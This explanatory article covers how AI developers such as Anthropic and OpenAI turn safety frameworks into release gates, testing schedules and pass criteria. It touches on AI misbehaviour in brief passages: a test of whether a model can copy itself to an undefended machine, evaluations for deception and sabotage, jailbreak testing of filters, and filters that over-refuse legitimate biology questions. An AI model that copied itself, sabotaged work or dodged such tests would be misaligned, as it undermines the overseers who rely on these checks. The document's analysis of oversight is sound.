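# Safety as a product requirement: how AI companies build safety sign-off into planning and release

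## What a safety gate is and why companies tie it to product planning

A safety gate is a point in development or release that an artificial intelligence (AI) model, or a single feature, may not pass until it meets stated safety conditions. The companies that build the most capable models, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, have published policies in which they promise to hold a model back under certain circumstances. Each company then has to turn that promise into something its product teams can plan around.

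Suppose a product team plans to launch a new model in two weeks. It has set the prices, and a few large customers are already trying the model. Testers then report that the model can give a novice real help with making a biological weapon. Under the company's policy, such a model can be released only with filters that reliably catch these requests, and the current filters let too many through, so the team cannot launch on schedule. Someone outside the team has the authority to hold the model back, so the team must lend engineers to the people building the filters, release a version that only vetted customers can use, challenge the test result, or ask for an exception.

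The policy in this example is a safety framework, a company's published policy that links dangerous model capabilities to required safeguards and decisions. It applies when a model reaches a capability threshold, a level of dangerous ability that calls for stronger safeguards. A safeguard is a measure that lowers risk, such as a filter on outputs, limits on who gets access, or protection of the model's weights (the learned numbers that a thief could copy to run the model elsewhere). To pass the gate, the model needs a sign-off, which is the recorded approval of a named person or body confirming that it meets the conditions.

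Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), or RSP, has a threshold similar to the one in the example. It covers models that could significantly help people with basic technical training, such as an undergraduate science degree, obtain and use chemical or biological weapons capable of catastrophic damage. Anthropic commits to maintaining a set of protections for these models called ASL-3, which it first activated in May 2025. The protections include automated filters, access controls for trusted users with exemptions from the filters, rewards for outsiders who find ways around the filters, and security controls. A designated employee, the Responsible Scaling Officer, approves the relevant decisions to develop or deploy a model.

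OpenAI's Preparedness Framework places gates at two points. A model that reaches the "High" threshold needs adequate safeguards before OpenAI deploys it, and one that reaches "Critical" needs them during development, whether or not the company plans to release it. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a comparison by METR, a research group that tests models for dangerous abilities, reproduces the wording. A product team would meet the High gate at launch, while a research team could meet the Critical gate before any product exists.

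### Why a blocked launch changes behaviour

In December 2024, Anthropic published a conversation among its co-founders that includes the best-known argument for making product teams pass safety gates. One founder recalled that in late 2022 he and Paul Christiano, a safety researcher, had wondered whether to cap the growth of models at some point until researchers had solved certain safety problems. Imposing a single cap and later lifting it seemed strange to them, so they turned to a series of thresholds, with tests at each one and stronger precautions as models improved.

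Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said the RSP blocks the plans of any part of the company that is out of line with its safety values. This, he said, repeatedly reminds everyone to make safety "a product requirement, part of the product planning process". He said new staff who are "not aligned" with those values "actually run into it", and must either adapt or find that the job does not work out. Chris Olah, another co-founder, argued that the RSP aligns every team's incentives with safety, because the company will block itself if it makes no progress on safety.

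Nick Joseph, a co-founder who led the training of Anthropic's models, had made a similar claim about the safety staff. In an interview with the podcast 80,000 Hours, recorded in May 2024, he argued that the RSP puts safety teams under the same pressure as product teams. Once a model reaches the ASL-3 level, the company's revenue from it depends on whether the safety teams can make it safe to deploy. Joseph liked that the company judges this work by asking "Did we succeed?" rather than by how much it spent or whether it tried. A safety team that holds up revenue will get attention and engineers, but it will also feel pressure to report success, a drawback Joseph did not dwell on.

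The argument for a safety gate is that a company's declared commitment to safety doesn't require a team that disagrees to change anything. The team can applaud the declaration and carry on. A gate delays the team's launch, and the revenue from it, until the safety condition is met. Because the team knows this in advance, it has a reason to start the safety work early or to dispute the condition openly while there is still time to change it. Either way, the disagreement comes to light well before the launch.

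To illustrate the incentive with invented figures, suppose the launch is worth $2 million a week and the filters take six weeks and $1.5 million of engineers' time to build. A team that builds them alongside the product pays $1.5 million and launches on time. A team that ignores them and is then blocked at the gate pays the same $1.5 million and also loses $12 million in revenue, for a total of $13.5 million. If the gate fails to block the launch, the team that ignored them pays nothing. On average, ignoring the filters is cheaper only when the chance of a block is below 1.5/13.5, or about 11%. Even a team that cared only about revenue would therefore build the filters if it thought a block was moderately likely.

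Written conditions also limit how staff can use safety objections. Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president, said in the founders' conversation that staff should not be able to use the word "safety" to derail a project, or to push one through, without saying what the worry is. Dario Amodei agreed, and compared needless warnings to a fire alarm that goes off every week. The founders also said they did not want to run a company in which safety staff consider only safety, product staff consider only the product, and leaders choose between them while knowing less than either. As a sign that Anthropic had avoided this, one founder mentioned hearing Mike Krieger, then the head of product, give reasons for not shipping a product yet. The founder did not name the product or say whether the company delayed it.

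### What the argument takes for granted

All of this works only if the gate is strict, the test detects the danger, and the company enforces the block.

Safety frameworks vary in strictness. Of the twelve METR compared in December 2025, nine included conditions for halting deployment and eight included conditions for halting development. A framework with neither may still require a company to test its models and protect their weights, but it places few constraints on a product team.

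Zach Stein-Perlman, who follows AI companies' safety commitments closely, replied to both Amodei's claim and Olah's that he would agree if Anthropic's RSP were stronger. He thought the policy quite insufficient to prevent a catastrophe, especially because Anthropic had not yet defined ASL-4, the next tier of protections. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis for the research group GovAI, note that Anthropic never clearly defined the ASL-4 standards and dropped its references to them when it rewrote the policy in February 2026.

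The rewrite also matters for the founders' argument because version 3 removed language that was in place when Amodei and Olah spoke. At the time, Anthropic described the RSP as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures that keep the risk acceptable. It now commits to keeping its ASL-3 protections whatever competitors do, but lists stricter measures as industry-wide recommendations that it "cannot commit to following" alone. It argues that if one careful developer paused while others went ahead, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace. Williams and Freund largely accept this reasoning. They point out that a footnote to the earlier promise already contained an escape clause, and they had doubted that Anthropic would ever pause.

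A Frontier Safety Roadmap, which is a public list of goals, replaces some of the old promises. Anthropic hopes it will serve as a forcing function, a rule or public goal that makes an organisation do work it would otherwise postpone. The company says the goals are not hard commitments. If a team misses one, the company has to admit it in public, which has real consequences but does not block a launch. The present text therefore provides less support for the incentive that Olah described in 2024, at least for dangers that the ASL-3 protections don't address.

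The founders were cautious about whether the tests detect the danger. Jared Kaplan, also a co-founder, said that working out the right evaluations and thresholds had proved much harder than expected, with a large grey area between models that are clearly safe and models that are clearly dangerous. Another speaker said part of the difficulty is that testers can easily show that a model can do at least a certain thing but struggle to show that it can do no more, since an untried trick might bring out further ability. Joseph's description of the early tests for biological weapons fits this. They began with multiple-choice questions, on the theory that a model that hadn't improved much on them probably couldn't help very much, and Joseph conceded that this was not a perfect evaluation.

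Enforcing a safety gate is awkward because the executives who block a launch give up the same revenue as the product team. Williams and Freund report that this problem was one of the justifications for the 2026 rewrite of Anthropic's policy. Under the old policy, declaring that a model had reached a higher threshold would have triggered very costly measures or even a pause, so Anthropic had an incentive not to declare it. The threat of a blocked launch is meant to make product teams take safety seriously, but it can also lead the whole company to interpret its own test results generously.

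These weaknesses compound each other. In the invented example, if the test catches one dangerous model in three and leadership enforces one block in three, a dangerous model has a one in nine chance, or 11%, of being blocked. The team then no longer gains anything by preparing. If the condition itself is lax, the team can prepare, pass and launch without making the model much safer.

Stein-Perlman also doubted that the RSP was as relevant to most of Anthropic's staff as the founders' conversation suggested. One of the founders said that practically every team produces evaluations, which suggests the policy is widely relevant. But a team can take part in testing without ever changing a product plan because of a threshold, and someone who works on billing or the app's interface may never deal with a gate. A survey asking employees to name the thresholds and say whether the policy had ever changed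 their work would be better evidence than either side's impressions.

### From company policy to law

Anthropic published the first safety framework in September 2023. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies agreed to write their own. Four more joined them later, and by December 2025 METR counted twelve published frameworks. California's SB 53, in effect since 1 January 2026 (Center Forward, 2026), requires large developers to write a framework, publish it and comply with it. The law makes a company's published conditions legally binding but lets the company choose most of them. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, and in November 2026 the state's attorney general announced a unit to enforce it, according to EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026). Illinois passed a third such law in July 2026 that also requires a yearly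 independent audit, but the framework and audit duties start in January 2028, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). In the European Union, companies that sign the Code of Practice, which gives detailed guidance on the AI Act, must define measurable tiers of risk, including at least one that the model has not reached. The US federal government has opposed state laws of this kind, as CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* recounts, and in June 2026 it set up only a voluntary scheme for testing models before release. Some companies now keep a separate document for regulators. OpenAI (2026) published one in May for the Californian and European rules, still based on its Preparedness Framework.

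Most accounts of how gates work inside these companies come from people with a stake in how the gates are judged. Amodei, Olah and Joseph all helped to found Anthropic, and Anthropic itself produced the founders' conversation. Joseph's interviewer did raise objections, including that companies might simply drop their policies, and Joseph said that designing the RSP was not his direct role. Outside research is not wholly separate from the industry either. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report with Scott Singer as lead writer, describes SB 53 as trusting companies to design their own practices while giving public bodies the power to verify what they claim. One of the report's writers has since joined Anthropic, and one of its advisers has joined OpenAI. Outsiders can compare successive versions of a framework and see which models a company releases and when. But they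 depend largely on what the company and its staff disclose to learn which launches a gate delayed or should have delayed.

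## Turning a commitment into requirements a team can meet or miss

A promise such as "we will not let the model help novices make biological weapons" is too vague for a team to meet or miss. It leaves open which versions of the model it covers, how much help is too much, who does the work, and what happens if the work is late. Before a team can plan around it, someone has to rewrite it precisely enough that two people who disagree about the risk could look at the same record and agree on whether the team met it.

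Here is one such rewrite. The threshold follows Anthropic's policy, and the numbers are invented.

| Part | Requirement |
|---|---|
| Scope | Every model that has reached the novice weapons threshold, or that testers cannot show to be below it, on every product and partner platform open to the public |
| Test | Twenty attackers who did not build the filters each spend 15 hours trying to get detailed answers to ten fixed questions that biologists consider useful to a weapon-maker |
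| Pass mark | No attacker gets usable answers to more than one of the ten questions |
| Owner | The head of safeguards engineering, by name |
| Evidence | A log of every attempt in every run, with the exact versions of the model and the filters |
| Due point | Two weeks before the planned release, with a new test if the model or the filters change |
| Consequence | The model stays off general release until it passes; vetted customers may keep using it |

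Anthropic has publicly committed to filters at least as robust as its first Constitutional Classifiers, which it built to catch requests about weapons. It can keep this promise even as attackers adapt, and it says it can't guarantee results against them. But if attackers get better, filters only as strong as the first ones will let more of these requests through.

### What goes wrong when a part is missing

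If nobody writes down the scope, a team can put filters on the company's own app and leave a partner's cloud service for later, believing that the partner is responsible for it. A company can also narrow the scope as the deadline approaches. In May 2025, the month it first activated ASL-3, Anthropic amended its policy so that the security standard no longer had to stop sophisticated insiders or insiders compromised by a state. The policy had previously explicitly excluded only insiders who were both sophisticated and compromised by a state. Anthropic argued that a catastrophe was more likely to come from a widely shared jailbreak, a trick that gets past a model's safeguards, than from theft, and that few employees could steal a model. The argument is reasonable, but it would have been more convincing if Anthropic had made it earlier, when the standard was not about to take effect.

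If the requirement is only to "test the filters", the team can pick a test it expects to pass. Weak testing can also make a model appear to be below the threshold at which the requirement applies. In an October 2024 entry in its public log of policy changes, Anthropic (2026) admitted that some of its tests had lacked basic elicitation, the effort testers make to bring out the most a model can do. The missing techniques included letting the model reason step by step and taking the best of several answers. Anthropic thought it unlikely that the tests had badly underestimated its models.

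A requirement that a filter block 99% of harmful requests can still be lax. If the filter just meets it, an attacker who makes 100 independent attempts has a 63% chance of getting at least one through (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.63). The requirement in the table therefore measures what an attacker achieves in 15 hours of trying. It would also need a limit on how many legitimate questions the filters block, because otherwise a team could pass by making the model refuse to discuss biology.

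Without a named owner, each team can finish its own piece and assume someone else is connecting them. The owner can also run the test repeatedly and report only the run that went well, unless a full log is required. If the filters have a 30% chance of passing any one test, they have an 83% chance of passing at least once in five tries. The deadline has to leave time for repairs but fall late enough that the team tests the model it will ship.

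The consequence determines whether anyone cares about the other six parts. Anthropic recently showed that it will accept a visible consequence. Johnson (2026), in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*, reported that the company had held back a new model to strengthen its safeguards against unauthorised hacking. Dario Amodei said he could extend the delay "if we are not satisfied with our safety and security progress by January". His statement includes a date and a consequence, but the pass mark is whether the executives are satisfied.

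### The bug bar

Microsoft had a similar difficulty with ordinary software. Under its Security Development Lifecycle, a set of security practices that runs from design to release, staff once used a method called DREAD to score each security flaw on several qualities, including the damage it could do. In an example from Microsoft (2010), two colleagues, Doug and Tina, give the same reason for their damage scores but choose different numbers. The team fixes the flaw before release if Tina finds it first, but may well postpone the fix and ship the product with the flaw if Doug does.

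Microsoft concluded that it couldn't rely on such scores and replaced them with a "bug bar", a table that defines classes of severity before anyone finds a flaw. In Microsoft's *SDL Security Bug Bar (Sample)*, a Critical flaw in a server is one that lets a worm spread across a network or lets an attacker take over the machine with no way to avoid it. An Important flaw has similar effects, but only outside the default settings or where some protection can help prevent them. The sample also allows staff to lower some ratings, for example from Critical to Important if a flaw exists only in server products and the attack needs a user to do something.

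The class then determines how quickly the team must act. Microsoft's *Establish security standards, metrics, and governance* advises teams to set deadlines for fixes by severity and never to relax the bar once it is set, though they should update it as threats change. Under the version of the Windows bar that Microsoft (2021) published, if an attacker can combine a lesser flaw with the software's normal behaviour to do something worse, staff rate the flaw by the worse result.

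An AI company could write a similar table for jailbreaks. A technique would be Critical, and would block the release, if it got the model to answer most of the ten questions and a novice could copy it from a web forum. One that takes an expert several hours and gets an answer to one question might be Important, with a fix due in 30 days. Following the Windows rule, staff would judge a technique that extracts harmless-looking fragments by what someone could assemble from them. If an attack turns up nine days before a launch, the product team can still dispute its class, but it can't add a new class for flaws that are inconvenient to fix.

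The comparison has limits. A jailbreak may work once in fifty attempts and then fail for an hour, so the classes need success rates as well as descriptions. A bug bar also ranks only the flaws that someone has found, so a short list may reflect either strong filters or incomplete testing.

### Three goals inside Anthropic

The fullest inside account of how such requirements affect a company comes from Holden Karnofsky, who advises Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer. He helped METR develop the idea of these policies in 2023 and later led the drafting of version 3 of Anthropic's RSP. When that version came out in February 2026, he published his own views on what had worked under the old one. He was defending the rewrite, so he had a reason to emphasize the old policy's faults, though he was partly responsible for some of them.

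He counts resistance to jailbreaks under ASL-3 as a partial success. In October 2024, Anthropic planned to back up its filters and access controls with slower monitoring of completed exchanges and a rapid response to new jailbreaks. The work involved many teams with different managers and priorities. Engineers had to build the filters into the systems that serve customers, keep the filters running smoothly and cheaply without weakening them, and rework those systems whenever the filters changed. Other staff had to respond to customers whose harmless requests were blocked and decide who should be exempt. They also had to make sure partners offering the models on other platforms ran the same filters under the same rules.

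Karnofsky believes Anthropic would not have reached this level of protection without something like the RSP. Researchers prioritized the filters largely because of it, and it was easier to get help from busy people because everyone knew leadership supported the goal. A written report on the safeguards also helped, because when colleagues proposed changing the filters or granting an exemption, someone would often point out that they would have to explain the change in the next update. Karnofsky is much less sure that the result was worth the effort. Outsiders also cannot compare the result with what Anthropic would have done without a policy.

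The goal for ASL-3 security went less well, because staff read it in incompatible ways. Some thought the company had to stop a technically sophisticated employee with authorised access from stealing a model's weights, which Karnofsky considers unrealistic in the time available. Others thought the goal excluded such employees, and he believes Anthropic probably met that lower standard without needing some of its most prominent new controls. These included limits on how fast data can leave the company's systems, which make it harder to copy very large files of weights. He thinks they were a fairly good bet but worries that they drew attention away from duller, broader security work. Stating the scope clearly would have settled which attackers the goal covered, though the company could still have chosen the wrong controls.

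Although the policy never spelled out the next levels, ASL-4 and ASL-5, staff generally understood that Anthropic would have to protect its weights from state-backed attackers, and perhaps make its filters equally hard to beat. Leadership thought there was a reasonable chance that models would reach the relevant thresholds within two years. Karnofsky saw no plausible way to be ready by then without pausing development or restricting deployment severely enough to have a similar effect. The urgency that had driven ASL-3 disappeared. Staff could try long shots that would probably waste effort, or they could improve security gradually and hope that the thresholds were further off.

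He concludes from these cases that a target works best as a forcing function when it is ambitious, achievable and robustly beneficial. He compares an achievable target to a runner's personal best, which motivates the runner more than the world record does. He calls a target robustly beneficial if it would still look like a good use of effort when circumstances changed or other safety work turned out to matter more.

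### When achievable targets are easy ones

A company free to choose achievable targets may choose easy ones. When Anthropic drew up its new goals, Karnofsky and colleagues asked who would have to be involved and whether those people thought the work was doable. That is a sensible way to avoid unrealistic goals, but it gives the people who will do the work a say in how hard it is. Karnofsky concedes that nothing in the policy's text compels a company to set good goals. He relies instead on committed employees and on outsiders who can compare one company's published goals with another's.

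The goals in Anthropic's Frontier Safety Roadmap provide a first test of the objection. This is how they stood on 19 October 2026, according to Anthropic (2026) and its archive of earlier versions.

| Goal | Target date | Position |
|---|---|---|
| Start experimental security projects ("moonshots") | 1 April 2026 | Met; two follow-on projects "broadly achieved", one after a delay |
| Write an internal report on how long to keep customers' data | 1 April 2026 | Met on 29 March |
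| Publish policy proposals for managing AI risk | 1 July 2026 | Logged as met on 8 July |
| Check models and training data against Claude's Constitution, Anthropic's statement of how its models should behave | 1 October 2026 | Retired, partly unfinished |
| Find jailbreaks better than outside bounty hunters do | 1 January 2027 | Met on 6 October |
| Automate investigations of attacks | 1 January 2027 | Open |
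| Record and monitor all critical AI development ("eyes on everything") | 1 January 2027 | Open |
| Strengthen security across the company | 1 July 2027 | Open, with two areas added |
| Propose how governments can support evaluators embedded in companies | 15 December 2026 | Added in October |
| Propose ways for governments to target the pace of AI development, or explain why not | 15 January 2027 | Added in October |

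Anthropic judges for itself whether it has met its goals. It logs each change with a date and keeps the old wording, and its policy requires it to discuss changes and missed goals in its Risk Reports, which it publishes every three to six months. Full-time staff, the board and the trust that helps oversee the company see the full Roadmap, while the public sees a redacted version. Some of the wording also leaves Anthropic a good deal of discretion. The company-wide security goal, for example, calls for "a strong majority" of a list of improvements. If the list had 20 items and a team finished 13, Anthropic would decide whether that was a strong majority.

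Some of the goals on record were easy. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) preserves the confidence levels the company stated in advance. The company was "highly confident" that it would finish the data report, and it did so three days early. It then decided not to set a new goal on the subject, saying it had begun a major data retention project that other internal processes would keep moving.

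The moonshot grade was generous. One project was a small mock-up of a research environment under extreme security. Anthropic moved the deadline for its first phase from 15 May to 30 September so that staff could work on broader security, a defensible choice under Karnofsky's rule. But the team did little on the physical security controls in the project description, and Anthropic still judged that it had "broadly achieved the substantive components".

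The jailbreak goal is better evidence against the objection. Anthropic had only moderate confidence that it could build an internal method to match the combined efforts of hundreds of bounty hunters. It then built an automated system and compared it with outsiders' attacks on Anthropic's biological weapons filters, using eight questions on each of three generations of filters. Of the 24 comparisons, the system beat the best human submission in 23 and tied in the other. It took one or two days, while the bounties had run for weeks or months. Because outsiders' results set the pass mark, Anthropic couldn't quietly lower it after disappointing results, though it ran the bounty and graded the comparison.

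A perfect record would have suggested that Anthropic's goals were easy. A company that sets five independent goals, each with a 95% chance of success, has a 77% chance of meeting all five. If each goal has a 60% chance, that falls to 8%. By October, Anthropic had closed five of its February goals, counting four as met and retiring one. Five goals are too few to show whether the list was well judged or too easy. *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a critique posted on the forum LessWrong, found the Roadmap mostly very high level, with some good details. It also found little in Anthropic's plans that would constrain a company that already cared about safety.

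The timing of the open goals is a more serious test. Anthropic had expected to finish most of its Roadmap by the time AI could fully automate or dramatically speed up the work of top research teams, which it thought plausible as soon as early 2027. Under its policy, one way to cross the corresponding threshold is for AI-assisted research to double the pace of AI progress. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) quotes a filing of 10 November 2026 in which Anthropic said it had met this threshold. The company based this determination on its overall rate of progress and what it expects from future models, and did not think its newest released model had crossed the threshold. "Eyes on everything", one of the measures it had planned for this threshold, was still open in October, with little time left before its target date of 1 January.

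### Requiring a result or requiring an activity

Several of these grades depend on whether a goal describes a result or an activity. Writing the data report was an activity, and Anthropic could complete it without making anyone safer. The goal for Claude's Constitution also included an activity, running an oversight process over a sample of training data. Anthropic ran the process, found nothing that its existing reviews had missed, and stopped running it routinely. Stopping may have been sensible, since a strict activity requirement would have kept staff running a check that seemed to add nothing. But a check can also find nothing because it is too weak to detect a problem. Planting a few known violations in the sample would help show whether the check was redundant or too weak.

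Activity requirements can make the work worse. Anthropic's early policy called for new capability tests every three months, which the company found pushed teams to test more often instead of more thoroughly. In 2024 it finished one round three days late and said the delay had improved the testing. It then revised the policy to lengthen the interval to six months. In the same revision, it stopped prescribing many individual safeguards for ASL-3 and instead specified the standard they had to meet.

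For the most advanced models, version 3 goes further and recommends that developers make "a strong argument" that the risk is contained. This standard can adapt to new evidence, but it has the same problem Doug and Tina had, since Anthropic acknowledges that developers may have very different ideas of good risk assessment.

A passing result also means little unless the testers tried hard to find a failure. Suppose the filters have a serious hole that a skilled attacker finds, on average, once per 100 hours of work. A 20-hour test will miss it about 82% of the time, and the team can then truthfully report that every attack failed. A 300-hour test will miss it about 5% of the time. The requirement at the start of this section therefore sets both the effort, at 20 attackers for 15 hours each, and the result.

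Microsoft combined the two in a similar way. Its older guidance required teams to test code that reads files from untrusted sources by "fuzzing" it, which means feeding it malformed files to see whether it breaks. Teams then had to fix whatever they found according to the bug bar. A team could fail by skipping the fuzzing or by leaving a blocking flaw in place.

Anthropic's jailbreak goal sets a demanding target for the attackers but doesn't say how well the filters must perform. The automated system could beat every bounty hunter because the filters still had holes, and the published comparison doesn't include how much dangerous information its attacks extracted. To turn that success into a release requirement, Anthropic would have to add a limit on how many of the eight questions the system can still unlock when the model ships.

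## Putting safety work on the release schedule

Product planners usually work backwards from a date. If an app launches in June and translation takes three weeks, the translators start in May. A safeguard against weapons requests has no such date, because the company needs it when a model becomes able to help with a weapon, and nobody knows in advance which model that will be. Nick Joseph told 80,000 Hours that the hard thing for Anthropic's safety teams was that "their deadline isn't a date". About once a week, someone from those teams asked him when the first ASL-3 model would arrive.

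Companies test models before finishing them, set the tests to trigger well before a model becomes dangerous, and start building some safeguards based on forecasts that they will be needed. A team that waits for proof that a model is dangerous will probably miss the launch date, while building every conceivable safeguard in advance would waste much of the work.

### Testing an unfinished model

Claude 3 was the first model Anthropic put through the whole process, in early 2024. Joseph said that "all of our planning was contingent" on the results. Testers worked on a checkpoint, a saved copy of the model from partway through training, while staff were still writing the tests. The training team had to coordinate with the testers to avoid halting the run just because the tests weren't ready. Joseph thought the testing took little computing power but much more of people's time, partly because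 a company needs its best researchers to bring out what a model can do. A release schedule therefore needs to reserve time from those researchers as well as computers for testing.

The testers could start before the model had learned to refuse harmful requests, because they were measuring what it was able to do, whether or not it would refuse. They tested for dangerous abilities, which Anthropic called red lines, and for abilities well short of those, which it called yellow lines. One yellow-line test checked whether a model could copy itself to a machine with no defences, which is much easier than spreading across the internet while people try to stop it. The gap between the two lines is the safety buffer. Once a model crosses a yellow line, the company has until the red line is reached to show that the test was flawed, switch on stronger precautions, or stop training. Joseph said it would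 be "really scary" if the gap amounted to a week of training.

At the time, Anthropic measured the gap in effective compute, which is the computing power used in training, adjusted for improvements in training methods. It planned to test again whenever effective compute had grown fourfold, and its policy mentioned a sixfold buffer. Suppose a model falls just short of the yellow line at one test. By the next test, its effective compute may have grown fourfold, so a further 1.5-fold increase would take it to the red line. If training runs at a steady rate and testers take the second checkpoint in week 8, the model could reach the red line in week 12. If the tests take three weeks, the company has one week left to act on the results.

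Joseph acknowledged that a model could overshoot a yellow line by a fair amount because of when the tests happened. When his interviewer raised a critic's view that the buffer between the yellow and red lines was too small, Joseph answered that its size was a judgement call. He also said that the jump from Claude 2 to Claude 3 had been bigger than the buffer. A company that tested only finished models could therefore have gone from below a yellow line to beyond a red one in a single generation, and might then have had to delete a model it had just paid to train. In October 2024, Anthropic admitted that it had not explicitly designed its tests in one area to establish the sixfold buffer, and that its methods could not predict the size of a buffer with confidence.

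A company can widen the buffer by setting the trigger at a lower success rate. Joseph noted that training a model from 10% success to 70% is often easier than training it from nothing to 10%, so a model that manages a dangerous task one time in ten may already be close to succeeding most of the time. But a very low trigger will delay harmless models, and staff may come to resent the tests.

Training compute has since become a poorer guide to when a company should test. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) says that advances in reasoning can unlock new abilities with less training than before, and that OpenAI therefore releases improved models more often. The company runs automated tests on every covered model before deployment, and adds a checkpoint during development if its forecasts suggest that the model could pose a severe risk before release.

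Under the version of its policy that took effect in July 2026, Anthropic publishes its regular Risk Reports on a calendar schedule rather than tying them to releases. It also publishes a separate analysis when it releases a model that it considers significantly more capable than those it has already analysed. For a model that it uses only internally, it has 30 days after reaching a similar judgement about certain risks. The company says it cannot yet specify in much detail which tests will show that a model has crossed a threshold, so a product team can't work backwards from those tests when planning a release.

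### Starting before the result

OpenAI's framework tells staff to begin work on safeguards once a model "appears likely to cross" a threshold, even without a formal finding, but doesn't specify how likely. For AI that speeds up AI research, the framework uses the High threshold as advance notice of the Critical one. By the time a model reaches High, OpenAI expects to have made significant progress on the safety research, operations and security it will need at Critical.

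In December 2025, OpenAI said in *Strengthening cyber resilience as AI capabilities advance* (2025) that it was "planning and evaluating as though each new model could reach 'High' levels" of hacking ability. A model at that level could write working attacks on well-defended systems using previously unknown flaws, or give meaningful help with stealthy intrusions into companies and industrial sites. OpenAI's models had improved quickly on capture-the-flag challenges, in which the solver breaks into a practice system to find a hidden piece of text. Scores rose from 27% for GPT-5 in August 2025 to 76% for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in November, and the company expected the trend to continue. OpenAI had issued a similar warning about biological weapons, according to Axios' *New OpenAI models likely pose "high" cybersecurity risk, company says* (2025).

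At that pace, the score would have reached 100% within two months, although two scores from two models are weak evidence of a trend. The exercise could then have shown no further improvement. Planning for the threshold made sense partly because one of the ways to tell that models were approaching it would soon stop working.

The assumption also gives safeguards staff a deadline, the next model's launch. They can start much of the work OpenAI described before a model is finished, including systems that detect abuse and send risky requests to a weaker model, and a scheme to give vetted defenders more access. Still, the statement commits OpenAI only to planning. The gate depends on a later finding that a model has reached High. Outsiders can't tell from the post whether work on any safeguard started sooner because of the assumption.

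Anthropic made a comparable choice about AI that automates AI research. In February 2026 it judged that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed its threshold for this capability, but said this was becoming harder to rule out with confidence. It had already promised to write a sabotage risk report for every future frontier model clearly more capable than Opus 4.5, so staff could schedule the report without waiting to learn whether a model had crossed the threshold.

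### A worked schedule

In an invented example, a company plans to launch a model in week 20. Testers take a checkpoint in week 8 and need three weeks to find out whether it has crossed a threshold. If it has, the company needs ten weeks to build the safeguards, four weeks to red-team them (have people attack them to find holes) and one week to decide.

| Step | Length | Safeguards start after the result | Safeguards start in week 5 |
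|---|---|---|---|
| Test the checkpoint | 3 weeks | Weeks 8 to 11 | Weeks 8 to 11 |
| Build the safeguards | 10 weeks | Weeks 11 to 21 | Weeks 5 to 15 |
| Red-team them | 4 weeks | Weeks 21 to 25 | Weeks 15 to 19 |
| Decide | 1 week | Weeks 25 to 26 | Weeks 19 to 20 |
| Launch | | Week 26 | Week 20 |

Waiting for the result delays the launch by six weeks if the model has crossed the threshold. Say the delay costs $120 million. Starting in week 5 avoids it, but if the model turns out to be below the threshold, the company has paid for six weeks of unneeded work by the time the result arrives, at a cost of $15 million. If p is the chance that the model crosses, starting early is cheaper when:

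p × 120 > (1 − p) × 15

This holds when p is greater than 15/135, or about 11%. At a 30% chance of crossing, waiting costs $36 million on average and starting early costs $10.5 million.

Starting in week 8 as a compromise doesn't help. If costs build up evenly, each week of waiting risks $20 million of delay to save $2.5 million of possibly unneeded work, so the break-even chance is the same 11% for every week. The case for starting early is stronger if the work can be reused, and OpenAI expects many safeguards to carry over from one deployment to the next. If two thirds of the early work would be useful for a later model, the waste falls to $5 million and the break-even chance to 4%.

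The calculation leaves out the danger of an unsafe release. A company facing a six-week delay may be tempted to release with weaker safeguards, and starting early removes much of that temptation for whoever can move the launch date. The value of p also has to be estimated, and a manager who doesn't want to spend the $15 million can argue for 10%. The team should therefore record its estimate, and who made it, before anyone works out which option is cheaper.

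Even the early schedule leaves no time for repairs. Suppose there is a 40% chance that the attackers find a hole that takes two weeks to fix and two more to retest. The launch would then slip to week 24 at a cost of $80 million, which makes the expected cost $32 million. Starting the safeguards in week 1 would leave time for the repair but waste another $10 million if the model proved harmless. The extra four weeks are worth the money if the chance of crossing exceeds 10/42, or about 24%. With the earlier start, the attackers would begin in week 11 on a less finished model, so they would have to repeat their best attacks on the one that ships.

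### How much time the testers get

Testing comes late in a schedule, so earlier delays tend to shorten it. In April 2025, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had cut the time for safety testing from months to days, according to Semafor's *OpenAI slashes time given to safety testing as it races to innovate* (2025). According to Investing.com's *OpenAI cuts back on AI model safety testing* (2025), the story relied on eight people familiar with the matter and described tests that had become less thorough, with fewer resources. City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in 'reckless' AI push* adds that testers sometimes had less than a week, compared with six months for GPT-4. The word "reckless" came from someone who was testing OpenAI's models at the time.

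Asked about the story, an OpenAI spokesperson pointed to the company's new Preparedness Framework, which came out four days after the story. OpenAI says in *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) that it has built a growing set of automated tests that can keep up with faster releases, and that experts still carry out "deep dives" to check that those tests measure the right things. Automation is a fair answer to the complaint that testing takes fewer days than it used to, but a weaker one to the complaint that testing has become less thorough, because OpenAI didn't say how long a deep dive lasts or how often one takes place. The framework itself treats the results of any single round of testing as a lower bound on what a model can do.

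The time outside evaluators get is better documented, because companies sometimes publish it. The blogger miclchen collected these figures in *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, with the help of an AI model, and spot-checked them. The list includes two models from 2026.

| Model | Outside evaluator | Time before release |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | UK AI Security Institute | 3 working days |
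| Claude Opus 4.6 | US Center for AI Standards and Innovation | One week |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Apollo Research, which tests models for deception and sabotage | Not stated; first checkpoint 12 days before launch |
| GPT-5.5 (April 2026) | SecureBio, a biosecurity group | 8 days |

Apollo gave no formal assessment of Opus 4.6 because it expected the experiments it needed to take significant time to develop. The British institute had spent eight days on Opus 4.5 less than three months earlier, but it had less time for Opus 4.6. By then, Anthropic was finding it harder to rule out dangerous abilities with its own tests.

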